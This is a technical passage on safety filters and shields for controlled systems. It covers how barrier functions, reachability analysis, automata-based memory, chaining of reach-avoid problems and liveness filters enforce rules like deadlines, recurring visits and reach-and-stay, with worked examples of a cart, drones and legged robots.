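So and colleagues tested their filter in a grid world with two agents, each of which can move one cell or stay put at each step. The specification requires the agents to reach a worksite within 60 steps, but not to enter it before they have their gear, and eventually to stay there for good. They have to keep returning to a pile of wood and a saw, and one of them must fetch a key before they go through any doors. They must never hit a wall, and they must always stay exactly two cells apart so that they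 neither collide nor lose contact.

One agent followed the specification while the other went to get coffee or, in another run, tea. The pair still met the specification when the filter enforced all of it. When the filter enforced only the wall and distance constraints, they stayed safe but blocked each other and never finished the job.

The other test used a small Crazyflie drone with a shorter specification and an agent that only headed for the worksite. The drone met the specification only with the full filter. With no filter, or with one that only handled avoidance, it crashed or got trapped.

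These are single demonstrations without success rates, and the theorem about deadlines doesn't fully cover them. In both tests, the deadline applies only to reaching the worksite. In the grid world, it also limits how late the agents can fetch the gear, because they can't enter the worksite without it. But no deadline applies to returning to the wood and the saw, so the theorem doesn't rule out a different agent that puts off those visits forever.

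The filter itself can also cause an agent to get stuck, even if the agent keeps trying to reach its goal. One example is the robot that stops in front of a flat obstacle directly between it and its goal. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, found that barrier filters can also make a system loop forever or let it drift away without limit, even though the original controller would have brought it to the goal. Stable stuck points can occur even when the safe set is convex, so a complicated obstacle isn't necessary.

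Training can help with this kind of deadlock. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) reports a test in which a system had to get round one circular obstacle. With the filter, the initial controller had a stable stuck point on the obstacle's edge, which caught every trajectory that started in a certain region. After training, all the trajectories in the test reached the goal. For a linear controller, at least one stuck point always remains, but it can be unstable, so that the slightest push frees the system. Such training makes reaching the goal more likely, but it doesn't prove that the next agent to use the filter will get there.

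### A fallback that has to act

To guarantee arrival, a filter has to hand control to its fallback policy when time is running out, not only when the system is close to danger. The liveness filter of Borquez and colleagues does this for a simulated rocket. It leaves the agent in control while the rocket can still reach the pad in the remaining time, and takes over when further delay could make that impossible. The agent was a planner that already tried to land but wasn't reliable enough on its own.

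*Filtering for Liveness* (van Wijk, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a task that must be repeated. Its simplest example is a drone that moves along a line at a speed of at most 1. The drone can determine its position only in certain stretches, each π long, with gaps of the same length between them. An ordinary barrier filter would keep the drone in the first stretch, so it could never reach a goal in a later one. If the rule instead lets the drone leave these stretches for up to π units of time, it has exactly enough time to cross each gap at full speed.

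The filter has two parts. A barrier function keeps the system in states from which a fixed backup controller would bring it back, after a set time, to the region it must revisit. A clock measures how long the system has been outside that region and hands control to the backup when only that set time is left before the deadline. In a simulated drone race, the camera had to see at least one of seven beacons every 6 seconds, and the backup needed 2.2 seconds to bring one into view. The agent could therefore fly freely within the barrier's limits for 3.8 seconds after losing sight of the beacons. The drone passed both gates, and the backup took over twice. The proof assumes that the drone moves exactly as the model predicts.

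The guarantee restricts what the agent can do. A deadline forbids trajectories that would have met the original requirement later, and if it is too short, no trajectory from some starting states can meet it. With a one-second limit, for example, the cart at p = 5 can't reach the charger in time. The agent also loses control for as long as the fallback needs. *Human-AI Safety* notes that a filter can work with any fallback policy whose success it can predict, but that a weak one forces it to intervene more often and confines the system to a smaller set of states. If the cart's fallback accelerates at only 1 m/s², it needs 2.8 seconds to reach the charger instead of two, so the agent has to give up control that much sooner. A headwind of 0.5 m/s² has a similar effect, because even full acceleration then takes 2.3 seconds.

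A filter that checks one action at a time cannot allow every acceptable way of reaching the target and nothing else. In the two-state example, waiting ten steps or a thousand before going to state 1 is acceptable, but a filter that permits every finite wait also permits waiting forever. Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the STARs*, give this lack of a most permissive strategy as one reason why liveness is harder to enforce than safety. They build on *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (2023), whose templates each describe infinitely many successful strategies but still leave some out.

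Anand and colleagues' filter gradually makes actions that lead to progress more likely, instead of handing over control suddenly. It works on agents that choose actions at random with certain probabilities. The filter counts how many times the agent could have made progress but didn't since it last made progress, multiplies the count by an adjustable number γ, and adds the result to the weight of the actions that make progress. It then rescales the weights into probabilities and removes any action whose probability is at or below a threshold.

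In the two-state system, suppose the agent goes to state 1 with a probability of 1% per step, γ is 0.1 and the threshold is 5%. After ten delays, the probability of going has risen to about 50%. After 188 delays, the probability of staying has dropped to 5%, so the filter removes that option and the system must go to state 1. With γ = 1, this happens after 19 delays. The settings and the agent's probabilities together create a deadline, even though the designer didn't specify one.

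For systems with finitely many states and known transitions, Anand and colleagues prove that the filtered agent meets the specification, including requirements without a deadline. They also tested the filter on a simulated lunar lander whose motion was too complex to model exactly. The agent had learned to land safely, but not necessarily on the pad. The filter modelled the motion on a crude grid, with each action moving the lander by one cell. With a well-chosen γ, the lander landed quickly and safely on the pad in 87% of 200 runs, but because the model is so rough, there is no proof that it will do so.

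## Turning richer rules into reach-avoid problems by adding memory

A designer can often turn a richer rule into a reach-avoid requirement by adding memory to the state, such as the variable that records whether the cart has been past p = 8. Engineers call this state augmentation, and it is the main reply to the 2023 claim. Barrier functions, reachability analysis and model predictive control all work on the enlarged state. The technique covers a large class of rules, but each addition makes the computation larger.

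### From a rule to an automaton

Suppose the track has a mud zone from p = 2 to p = 3 and a washing station from p = 4 to p = 5, which cleans only carts that pass at 0.5 m/s or slower. Everything past p = 7 is a clean room. The rule is that a cart that has been in the mud must wash before it enters the clean room. A muddy cart at p = 6 that drove through the washing station too fast can have the same position and speed as one that washed, but only the washed cart is allowed to enter the clean room.

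In temporal logic the rule is

G( *mud* → ( not *clean room* W *wash* ) )

The operator W, "weak until", works like "until" except that the second condition never has to come true. A dirty cart that stays out of the clean room forever therefore obeys the rule without washing.

Software can translate this formula into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of memory states. At each step the automaton reads which conditions hold for the cart and looks up its next memory state in a table:

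| Memory | Reads *mud* | Reads *wash* | Reads *clean room* | Reads none of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | dirty | clean | clean | clean |
| dirty | dirty | clean | violated | dirty |
| violated | violated | violated | violated | violated |

If the cart starts clean, drives through the mud and continues to the clean room without washing, the memory goes from "clean" to "dirty" to "violated" and stays there. The steps have to be short enough that the automaton gets a reading in every zone the cart crosses. At 4 m/s with half-second steps, the cart moves 2 m between readings and could cross the mud without a reading there. *Control Synthesis for Multiple Reach-Avoid Tasks via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) avoids this problem by assuming that the automaton receives a new reading whenever the system enters a region where different conditions hold.

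### Combining the automaton with the system

The designer then runs the automaton alongside the model of the cart:

x(k+1) = f( x(k), u(k), d(k) )

q(k+1) = δ( q(k), L( x(k+1) ) )

Here q is the memory, L lists the conditions that hold in a state, and δ is the table. The pair (x, q) contains enough to predict what comes next, so it is a state in the ordinary sense. Computer scientists call the combined system a product.

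In the product, the rule is an avoid requirement whose failure set contains every pair with the memory "violated". Since the cart must never get there, one bit is enough in practice. The bit says whether the cart is dirty, and the failure set is "dirty and past p = 7". The avoid recursion keeps its form, with the memory carried along:

V(x, q, k) = min{ c(x, q), max_u min_d V( x′, q′, k+1 ) }

Here x′ and q′ are the state and memory one step later, and the margin c also depends on the memory. A dirty cart moving right must be able to stop before the clean room, so its safe set is v²/4 ≤ 7 − p. A clean cart that is already past the mud only has to stop before the wall, so its limit is v²/4 ≤ 10 − p. At p = 5.5 and v = 3, the cart needs 2.25 m to stop and would come to rest at p = 7.75, so this state is safe for a clean cart but unsafe for a dirty one.

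The designer has to compute the two safe sets together, because the bit can change as the cart moves. For example, a clean cart at p = 1.9 with a speed of 5 m/s can stop at p = 8.15, well before the wall. But it crosses the mud on the way and is too fast to use the washing station, so it ends up dirty in the clean room. The bit's jumps also complicate the differential equation of Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which assumes continuous dynamics. The designer has to solve it for clean and dirty carts side by side and link the two solutions where the bit jumps.

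### Safe and co-safe formulas

The same construction works for every safety property that linear temporal logic can express. *Universal Safety Controllers with Learned Prophecies* (2025) cites the standard result that each such formula has an equivalent deterministic safety automaton, which accepts a trajectory as long as the memory stays within a set of safe memory states. The memory states outside that set become the failure set. In the worst case, the size of the automaton can grow doubly exponentially with the length n of the formula, and 2^(2^n) is about four billion for n = 5. But many practical rules, like the one about the mud, need only a few memory states.

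A formula is co-safe if every run that satisfies it does so within finitely many steps and nothing later can undo this. *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (2026) translates co-safe formulas into automata with accepting states that the memory can never leave. The target set contains every pair of a system state and an accepting memory state, so completing the task means reaching the target. Ordinary reach-avoid, *safe* U *goal*, is co-safe.

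*Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an underwater robot that has to visit a shipwreck and a school of fish, in either order, while avoiding coral reefs. The robot's position doesn't show which of the two it has already visited, so two bits of memory record this. If the robot sees nothing, then the shipwreck, then nothing, then the fish, the memory leaves its starting state when the robot sees the shipwreck and reaches the accepting state when it sees the fish. The mission is a reach-avoid problem in the product of the robot's state and the memory, where the target is "both visited" and the failure set is the coral.

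Designers can also combine several rules by running their automata in parallel. *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (2026) defines the combined memory as the list of the individual memories, so the numbers of memory states multiply. Ten rules with one bit of memory each give up to 1,024 combined states. If the product is finite, a computer can solve the resulting reachability game by working backwards from the target, in time polynomial in the product's size.

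For continuous systems, the guarantee can be weaker. *Control Synthesis for Multiple Reach-Avoid Tasks* applies Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to co-safe formulas without the "next step" operator. Its method is sound but not complete, so any controller it finds is correct, but it may fail to find one that exists.

### Timers

The rule that the cart must charge at least every 60 seconds needs a timer τ that rises by one per second and resets to zero when the cart is in the charger. The failure set is τ > 60.

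As with the wall, the filter has to act before the cart reaches the failure set. If the cart is to the right of the charger and accelerates left at 2 m/s², it reaches the edge of the charger after

T = ( v + √( v² + 4(p − 1) ) ) / 2

seconds. It can therefore meet the next deadline if τ + T ≤ 60. From rest at the wall, T is 3, so the filter can let the cart stand there until the timer shows 57. At p = 6 and v = 2, T is about 3.4 seconds, and the cart has to turn back when the timer reaches about 56.6. The two requirements don't conflict here, because full acceleration to the left is also the braking manoeuvre that keeps the cart off the wall.

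Like any deadline, the 60-second limit makes this a safety property, so a filter can enforce it even on an agent that always waits.

### Rules about actions

Some rules restrict what the agent does rather than where the system is. If such a rule compares an action with earlier ones, the designer can add the previous actions to the state. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2025) mentions a robot that must not turn left twice in a row. Its filter needs to store only the last turn.

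Suppose the cart chooses an acceleration ten times a second and, to spare its motor, may change it by at most 1 m/s² from one choice to the next. The previous acceleration becomes a third state variable, because safety now depends on it. Without this limit, a cart moving at 4 m/s needs 4 m to stop. With it, a cart that has just been accelerating at 2 m/s² must first step down through 1, 0 and −1 before it can brake fully. During those three steps it covers 1.22 m and ends up back at 4 m/s, so it needs 5.22 m to stop. At p = 5 and v = 4, the cart is therefore safe if it was already braking at 1 m/s² and unsafe if it was accelerating at 2 m/s².

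### Barriers that change with time

A deadline counted from the start of the task needs no resetting timer, only a clock. For barrier functions, this means letting h depend on time as well as on the state. The barrier condition gains one term, the rate at which h changes because time passes:

∂h/∂t + ∇h·f + ∇h·g u ≥ −α(h)

Suppose the cart starts at rest at p = 5 and has to reach the charger within 10 seconds. One suitable barrier is h = 10 − t − T, where T is the time the cart still needs to reach the charger. If h never falls below zero, T must be zero by t = 10, so the cart has arrived. With α(h) = h, the filter lets the cart stand still for seven seconds and then makes it move. A larger α would let it wait for nearly eight seconds, the longest wait that still leaves enough time.

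Most systems have no simple formula for T, so designers often choose a schedule instead. For example, they might require the cart to be within 5 − t/2 metres of the charger at time t. A cart that keeps to this schedule arrives on time, but it has to set off within about two seconds, so the schedule rules out many trajectories that would have met the deadline. *Safety-Critical Control Under Timed Reach–Avoid Specifications* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) credits Lindemann and Dimarogonas with the first time-varying barriers for signal temporal logic, but objects that such methods depend on a schedule of this kind for each part of the formula.

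Their own method replaces the schedule with a planner. It handles formulas that join "always" and "eventually" requirements with "and". Each requirement has a time window and contains no other temporal operator. For an "always" requirement, the barrier is active only during the window, and the proof assumes the system is already in the required set when the window opens. For an "eventually" requirement, the planner must at every moment have a plan that ends in the target. Near the deadline, the plan's horizon shortens with the time left, so the set of acceptable states shrinks until only the target remains.

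Zhang and colleagues tested their method in a single simulation, in which a robot had to avoid a round obstacle for six seconds while visiting one region between 0.2 and 3 seconds and another between 3.2 and 6 seconds. It reached them at 2.77 and 5.76 seconds, shortly before each deadline, although the incoming commands were chosen without regard to the task. They acknowledge that their method needs more computation than the earlier planning and barrier methods they compare it with.

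Two of the 2023 paper's authors, Prithvi Akella and Aaron Ames, also worked on *Barrier-Based Test Synthesis for Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Timed Reach-Avoid Specifications* (Akella, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2023), which uses barrier functions to express requirements to reach a goal by a deadline while always obeying several safety conditions. They would therefore probably consider a deadline part of "reach-avoid" rather than an exception to their claim.

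### What the memory costs

On a grid with 100 points per variable, adding the charging timer raises the cart's 10,000 cells to a million. The mud bit has only two values, so it doubles the number of cells, and seven such bits would enlarge the grid about as much as one timer. A system with six variables already needs about four terabytes, and adding a timer would raise that to 400 terabytes.

The grid also makes the timer less accurate. With 100 points over 60 seconds, neighbouring points are about 0.6 seconds apart, so a filter that rounds towards safety may send the cart back that much too early.

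Adding memory can also make the safe set non-convex, which means that a straight line between two safe states can pass through unsafe ones. A cart at rest at p = 2 with the timer at 59 can still charge in time, and so can one at rest at p = 10 with the timer at 57. Halfway between them, at p = 6 with the timer at 58, the cart has two seconds left and needs 2.24. If the track had a second charger between p = −10 and p = −9, the safe set could even split into separate pieces. With 1.5 seconds left, a cart at rest can cover 2.25 m, so it is safe near either charger but not in the middle of the gap between them. Zonotopes and simple quadratic barriers describe convex sets, so they can cover only part of such a safe set.

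Model predictive control avoids the grid because it only has to update the memory along the candidate plan. The memory adds binary variables to the optimization and, for long deadlines, may require a longer horizon.

### Shields for systems with finitely many states

Computer scientists built safety filters with this kind of memory well before 2023 and called them shields. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2018) turned a safety formula into an automaton, combined it with a simplified model of the environment and solved the resulting game. They pointed out that such formulas are more general than a requirement to stay out of undesirable states.

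Their main example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. An agent opens and closes the inlet valve to save energy, and the tank must neither overflow nor run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. The inflow is between 1 and 2 litres per second when the valve is open, and the outflow is between 0 and 1.

The automaton for the formula has six working memory states, which record the valve's setting and whether it may change yet. The tank model has 100 water levels, giving 600 combinations in total. The game adds one state for every kind of violation and one for behaviour that contradicts the model. Solving it takes less than a second. The resulting shield blocks the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, because the valve would have to stay open for three seconds and could let in six litres while nothing flowed out.

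The set of game states from which the shield can always prevent a violation is the largest control invariant set of the product. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks an action only if some environment that fits the model could then force a violation. The guarantee holds only if the model includes everything the real environment can do. The learning agent also needs to see the shield's memory. Otherwise, its command to close the valve would sometimes work and sometimes fail at the same water level, for no reason the agent could see.

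They also tested shields on grid worlds, a simulated car and a version of Pac-Man, and computed each shield in less than seven seconds. The shielded agents learned faster, and the shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. These problems were small, but Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) explain that building a shield usually takes less computation than verifying the entire system because it needs only a small model of the aspects that matter for safety.

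When the agent can't observe the whole state, the shield needs a different kind of memory. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023) keep track of every state the system could be in, given its past observations and actions. If the cart's washing station sometimes failed without warning, this set would include both "clean" and "dirty" after a wash, and the shield would have to keep the cart out of the clean room. A system with n states has up to 2ⁿ − 1 such sets, so tracking the uncertainty can take far more memory than tracking the rule.

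### Shields for continuous systems

Ordinary linear temporal logic has only true-or-false conditions, so Alshiekh and colleagues had to divide the water level into steps. Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues instead allow conditions that compare numbers. Their method replaces each comparison with a true-or-false variable and adds a formula specifying which combinations are possible. Suppose the environment chooses a whole number x, the agent chooses y, and the rule contains the conditions "y > 9" and "y ≤ x". If x is 9, the agent can't make both true, and the added formula encodes this limit. Standard software can then build the shield, and a solver turns the shield's true-or-false choices back into numbers. In tests on 13 specifications, producing these numbers took 0.157 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.557 for an earlier method.

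In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025, first released in 2024) applied this approach to a robot that must find its way through an unknown room using 23 laser distance measurements. A shield that only prevented collisions often left the robot moving back and forth in front of an obstacle until time ran out. They therefore added a loop-avoidance rule, which forbids the robot to repeat an action in the same place within a certain number of steps. The shield stores recent positions, headings and actions in a queue and treats values that fall in the same grid cell as the same.

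Before using a shield, they check that it can always find an acceptable action, a property they call realizability. No program can perform this check for every rule that mixes numbers, time and memory, because such rules can nest an operator that refers to a variable's previous value. Without a limit on nesting, a rule has unbounded memory, and the check may run forever.

Kim and colleagues identify a class of rules, the anticipation fragment, for which the check always finishes. In this class, the current state and action must fully determine the next values of the variables in the rule. A rule that refers to earlier values can then be rewritten to refer to later ones. For a robot on a line, "the position is the previous position plus the previous step" becomes "if the position plus the step lies in region r, the next position will be in r". This works for the loop rule because that rule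 uses finitely many regions and a limited number of steps.

They compared the check with ordinary testing. The table shows in how many of 500 test runs the shield at some point found no acceptable action:

| Queue length | 3 action cells | 5 action cells | 30 action cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 288 | 6 | 0 |
| 100 | 336 | 30 | 0 |

With a queue of 100 and 30 action cells, testing found no problem, but the check showed that the shield could still get stuck. A queue of 100 can in principle block all 30 kinds of action in one place. Kim and colleagues therefore used a queue of 13 with 30 action cells, which passed the check. The following success rates are averages over 500 runs:

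| Agent | No shield | Collision rule | Collision and loop rules | Both rules, closest safe turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 87% | 87% | 90% | 92% |
| Partly trained | 77% | 76% | 79% | 80% |
| Fully trained, without laser data | 22% | 40% | 47% | 69% |

In the last column, the shield also picks the acceptable turn closest to the one the agent proposed. The collision rule reduced collisions to zero for all three agents, including the one without laser data, which had crashed in 78% of its runs. With the loop rule, that agent crashed in about 1% of runs because obstacles can fall between the laser beams. The first two agents each gained three percentage points from the loop rule, but results vary by about that much between batches of 100 test runs, so the agent without laser data provides the clearest evidence for the rule.

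The queue holds 13 entries of five numbers each, so a grid over all 65 numbers would be impossible. The check instead uses a logic solver to determine whether every combination of observation and memory leaves at least one acceptable action. This demanding condition suits a robot that moves in separate steps and has no momentum. The cart would fail it with the plain rule "don't hit the wall", because no action prevents a crash at p = 7 and v = 4. To make it pass, the designer would have to write the braking distance into the rule.

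Many specifications fail the check because their parts conflict. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, by Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), follows up this work with a method that finds a short sequence of events that no shield could handle. In one example, the environment chooses a whole number x and the shield answers with a whole number y. If x is below 2, the next y must be above 1, and if x is 2 or more, the current y must be below x. If the environment chooses 1 and then 2, the shield fails because its second y would have to lie strictly between 1 and 2. The method looks only a fixed number of steps ahead, so finding no such sequence doesn't prove that the shield will work.

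### When a rule translates exactly

A designer can translate a rule into a reach-avoid problem without changing its meaning if it meets two conditions:

1. A fixed number of extra variables can hold everything about the past that matters to the rule, and the designer can update them at each step from their old values, the state and the action.
2. Every violation happens at a definite moment, or every success does, or the rule consists of one part of each kind joined by "and".

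The table applies this test to several rules:

| Rule | Memory needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wash between the mud and the clean room | one bit | failure set |
| Charge at least every 60 seconds | a timer | failure set |
| Hold each valve setting for three seconds | the setting and a counter | failure set |
| Visit the shipwreck and the fish | two bits | target set |
| Don't repeat an action in the same cell within 13 steps | a queue | failure set |
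| Never return to an earlier position on an open floor | the whole path | no exact translation |
| Visit the charger infinitely often | none | no exact translation |

A limit on total energy use can also be turned into a reach-avoid problem by adding a running total as the extra variable. The 2023 paper's rule about turning in a prescribed direction would need at least a record of the robot's heading when it began to turn.

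For rules that pass, the 2023 claim describes only the form of the final problem, not a limit on what the designer can require. A rule that passes may still conflict with the physics, so that no controller exists, or the product may be too large for anyone to compute one.

The rule against returning to an earlier position is a safety property, but it fails the first condition for a robot that can move around an open floor, because no fixed number of variables can record every place the robot has been. On the cart's track, two numbers would be enough, the leftmost and rightmost points the cart has reached. For the robot, a designer can divide the floor into cells and keep one bit for each, but the new rule also forbids re-entering a visited cell at a point the robot has never been.

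The requirement to visit the charger infinitely often fails the second condition, because neither success nor failure ever happens at a definite moment. Adding a timer changes the rule, since a cart that returns after one minute, then two, then three, and so on forever, meets the original requirement but eventually misses every fixed deadline.

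## Tasks in sequence and tasks that must recur forever

As an alternative to using memory, a designer can solve a separate reach-avoid problem for each stage of a task and link the solutions, starting with the last stage. This method covers visiting targets in sequence, reaching a target and staying there, and staying within reach of a base. It doesn't directly cover a task that must recur forever, because such a task has no last stage to start from.

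### Solving the last stage first

Suppose the stretch from p = 9 to p = 10 is a loading dock, where the cart must collect a parcel and then take it to the charger without hitting the wall. If the designer solves the two trips separately, a cart that enters the dock at 3 m/s completes the first trip. But it needs 2.25 m to stop and has only 1 m of track left, so it hits the wall before it can deliver the parcel.

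Chaining prevents this by working backwards. The designer first solves the trip to the charger, which gives a value V₂ for every state. The first trip then gets a smaller target, which contains only the dock states from which the second trip can succeed:

V₁ = the reach-avoid value with target margin min{ r_dock, V₂ } and clearance c

At p = 9, the new target excludes speeds above 2 m/s. The designer repeats the step for each additional target. Hirsch and colleagues also chain their generalized reach-avoid tasks in this way for formulas with time limits.

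Sharpless, So and colleagues (2026) apply chaining to learning agents in *Bellman Value Decomposition for Task Logic in Safe Optimal Control*. They train one neural network to estimate all the linked values at once and another to choose the actions for every stage. In one test, a simulated vehicle had to visit targets in a fixed order without hitting buildings, and the method worked reliably with up to 128 targets. It outperformed all four comparison methods, one of which tracked the vehicle's progress with an automaton.

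The controller must track which stage it is in, because the best action at p = 5 depends on whether the cart has the parcel. For each "until" in the formula, So and colleagues show that one stored bit is enough to record whether it is time to switch to the next stage.

If the order of the targets doesn't matter, the problem becomes harder. The best score for "A or B" is the better of the two separate scores when there is no disturbance, because the controller can choose which one to pursue. "A and B" has no such shortcut, because the same actions have to achieve both. Sharpless and colleagues therefore rewrite "and" as a choice of what to do first:

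F *dock* and F *charger* = F( (*dock* and F *charger*) or (*charger* and F *dock*) )

Each bracket is now a chain. Two targets need three linked problems, one for each target alone and one for both. N targets need 2^N − 1, which is 1,023 for ten targets. Automata for any-order tasks grow in the same way, so chaining doesn't cause this growth or remove it. *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations* (Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) had worked out the case of two objectives, and *Exact Decomposition of Adversarial Dual-Objective Value Functions* (2026) treats it as a game against a disturbance.

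### When a disturbance breaks the chain

Without a disturbance, chaining gives the exact value of the whole task. In August 2026, Hirsch and colleagues showed that with a disturbance, exactness also requires that the task "obey the constraints until time s, then do the rest" never become easier as s gets later. This condition holds if the constraints stay the same or loosen after the first target, and also for tasks whose targets can be reached in any order under one shared set of constraints. It can fail if the constraints tighten, for example if the cart must drive more slowly once it carries the parcel.

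Their counterexample is a point on a line that starts at 0 at time 0. Its velocity is a disturbance between −1 and 1, and the controller has no influence at all. The point has to visit a first target and then a second one, and it must avoid an obstacle between the two visits:

| Time | Position | What is there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | below 1.5 | first target |
| 2 to 3 | 1.5 or below | obstacle, which counts only after the first target |
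| 3 to 4 | below 2.75 | first target again |
| 4 to 5 | anywhere | second target |

The task succeeds whatever the disturbance does. At time 1 the point is no further than 1, so just afterwards it is in the first target. If it then stays above 1.5 from time 2 to time 3, it misses the obstacle and only has to wait for time 4. Otherwise it is at 1.5 or below at some moment in that interval, and because its speed is at most 1, it is no further than 2.5 at time 3. It then enters the first target's later window, and that visit can count as the first one, with no obstacle left to avoid.

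Yet the chained value at the start is negative. From anywhere in the early window, the disturbance could push the point left into the obstacle, so chaining removes that window from the target. The disturbance can also push the point rightward from the start, taking it past 2.75 before time 3, so that it misses the later window. But the disturbance can't push both ways at once, and no trajectory fails.

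The error is on the safe side, because if the chained value is positive, the controller can reach the first target in a state from which it can guarantee the rest. *Control Synthesis for Multiple Reach-Avoid Tasks via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* claimed in 2025 that chaining finds exactly the states from which a sequence is feasible, even with disturbances. The counterexample seems to contradict this claim when the constraints tighten between targets, which the paper's definition of a sequence allows.

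### Reaching a target and staying there

To park in the charger, the cart has to reach it and never leave, which is written F G *charger* in temporal logic. Staying there is an avoid problem whose failure set is everything outside the charger. The solution contains the states from which the cart can stop inside, and these become the target of the trip. A cart arriving from the right has 1 m to stop, so it can enter at 2 m/s at most. If the cart must also avoid an obstacle on the way, engineers call the whole task reach-avoid-stay.

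A cart that enters the target at 3 m/s overshoots to p = −1.25, but it can come back and park, which also satisfies the formula. *Winning a Won Game* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of tasks in which such an overshoot is unacceptable: a robot jumping across a gap, and a racing car that must not fall behind again after it overtakes. The paper studies a strict version, in which the system must stay in the target once it enters.

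Their safety filter works for black-box systems, which a designer can simulate without having their equations. It uses two linked values:

1. The stay value is the best margin with which the system can remain in the target and out of the failure set forever.
2. The reach-avoid value has as its target the states where the stay value is zero or more. Its failure set also includes the rest of the target's interior, so the system can't enter the target in a state from which it would have to leave.

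Outside the states where the system can stay, the filter picks the action closest to the agent's proposal that keeps the reach-avoid value from falling too fast, even under the worst disturbance. Inside them, it applies the same rule to the stay value. Oh and colleagues prove that the two values together act as a barrier function. If the values are exact, then from almost every state where the task is possible, the filter keeps it possible and keeps the system in the target once it gets there. The proof doesn't guarantee that the system ever enters the target, because an agent could delay forever, like the one that never leaves state 0.

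They tested the filter on a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, which had to jump a 25 cm gap while a learned opponent pushed it with up to 30 newtons. The agent only walked towards the far side. Each filter had 1,000 attempts:

| Filter | Stayed safe | Reached the far side | Crossed, landed and stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid only | 85.6% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Reach-avoid | 63.4% | 87.4% | 63.3% |
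| Strict reach-avoid-stay | 86.9% | 89.7% | 86.9% |

The avoid-only filter did not require the robot to jump. The reach-avoid filter made it jump, but its guarantee ended at the far side, where the robot often fell. In 1,000 simulated races per filter, a car with the strict filter overtook an average of 9.6 opponents per race and finished 98.0% of races without a collision. With the avoid-only filter, the car was about as safe but overtook only once per race on average. With the reach-avoid filter, it finished only 56.8% of races without a collision.

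The comparison shows that the choice of specification matters. But the proof doesn't cover these learned values, and about one jump in eight failed. A real Go2 also made the jump, but Oh and colleagues give no success rate for it.

A disturbance makes the ordinary version of reach-and-stay harder to check. Suppose the opponent can blow the cart out of the charger with a gust, but only once, at a time it chooses. If the cart drives to the charger and returns there after any gust, it ends up parked for good whether or not the gust comes. But until the gust comes, the cart cannot guarantee from any state that it will stay in the charger, so chaining wrongly reports failure.

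### Always being able to return to base

Designers may also want a robot to always be able to return to its base, even if it never does. Suppose the track dips into a pit at p = 7, with sides too steep for the cart to climb. A cart in the pit can stand there undamaged forever, so it satisfies the rule against hitting the wall, but it can't get back to the charger.

This requirement reverses the usual chain. The designer first solves the reach problem to find the states from which the cart can get back, then solves an avoid problem with all other states as the failure set. The cart must therefore always be able to stop before the pit, which means v²/4 ≤ 7 − p when it is moving right. The second problem is necessary because a system might reach its base at a speed that carries it into a state from which it cannot return.

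Linear temporal logic can't express this rule, because its formulas describe what happens along one trajectory, not what else the system could have done. A cart that stands still at p = 5 has the same trajectory whether or not its motor is strong enough to take it home. So control methods can enforce at least one kind of requirement that can't be written in the logic researchers usually use to state those methods' limits.

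A filter that checks one action at a time is enough here, because an agent can put off its return forever without violating the requirement that it be able to return. Oh and colleagues cite a result from a 2025 paper by Begzadic and colleagues on bringing learning robots back to base. The result is that a reach-avoid value with a time limit is a valid time-varying barrier function.

### Why "infinitely often" is different

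In 1990 the computer scientists Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli sorted temporal properties into a hierarchy. One way to define its main classes is by how many of a trajectory's finite beginnings have to be acceptable:

| Class | Acceptable beginnings | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | all of them | G *safe* | never hit the wall |
| Guarantee | at least one | F *charger* | reach the charger once |
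| Recurrence | infinitely many | G F *charger* | keep coming back to the charger |
| Persistence | all from some moment on | F G *charger* | park in the charger for good |

When the task is to keep returning to the charger forever, the beginning of a run is acceptable if it ends in the charger. Recurrence tasks therefore follow the same pattern as the "infinite renewal properties" that Ligatti and colleagues found edit automata can enforce.

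Success or failure at recurrence never happens at a definite moment, so recurrence is neither a safety property nor a guarantee property. Nor is it equivalent to any finite combination of safety and guarantee properties joined by "and" and "or", whatever memory the designer adds. Linear temporal logic needs nothing more complex than recurrence and persistence, since every formula is equivalent to some combination of recurrence and persistence properties.

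Without disturbances, persistence is easier for a controller than recurrence, because its last stage is simply to stay in the target set. Recurrence requires every visit to the target set to leave the system able to return.

### Recurrence in finite systems

If a system has finitely many states, a recurring task can be solved as a series of ordinary reach problems. The computer starts with all the charger states and removes those from which the cart can't get back to a charger state. Some of the remaining states may have depended on the ones it removed, so it repeats the check with the smaller set. Every round removes at least one state or ends the process. When it ends, the cart can get from every remaining state back to a remaining state, so it can keep returning to a charger forever.

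This also gives a deadline for each return to the charger. The shortest route back never repeats a state, so in a system with n states it takes at most n steps. If the cart can visit the charger infinitely often, it can therefore do so with gaps of at most n steps. Adding a timer with this limit turns the requirement into an avoid problem that is solvable from exactly the same starting states.

Sharpless and colleagues express recurrence with a value that refers to itself. To visit the charger forever, the cart has to reach it in a state from which, one step later, it can again visit the charger forever:

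V = the value of reaching a state that is in the charger and has a good V at the next step

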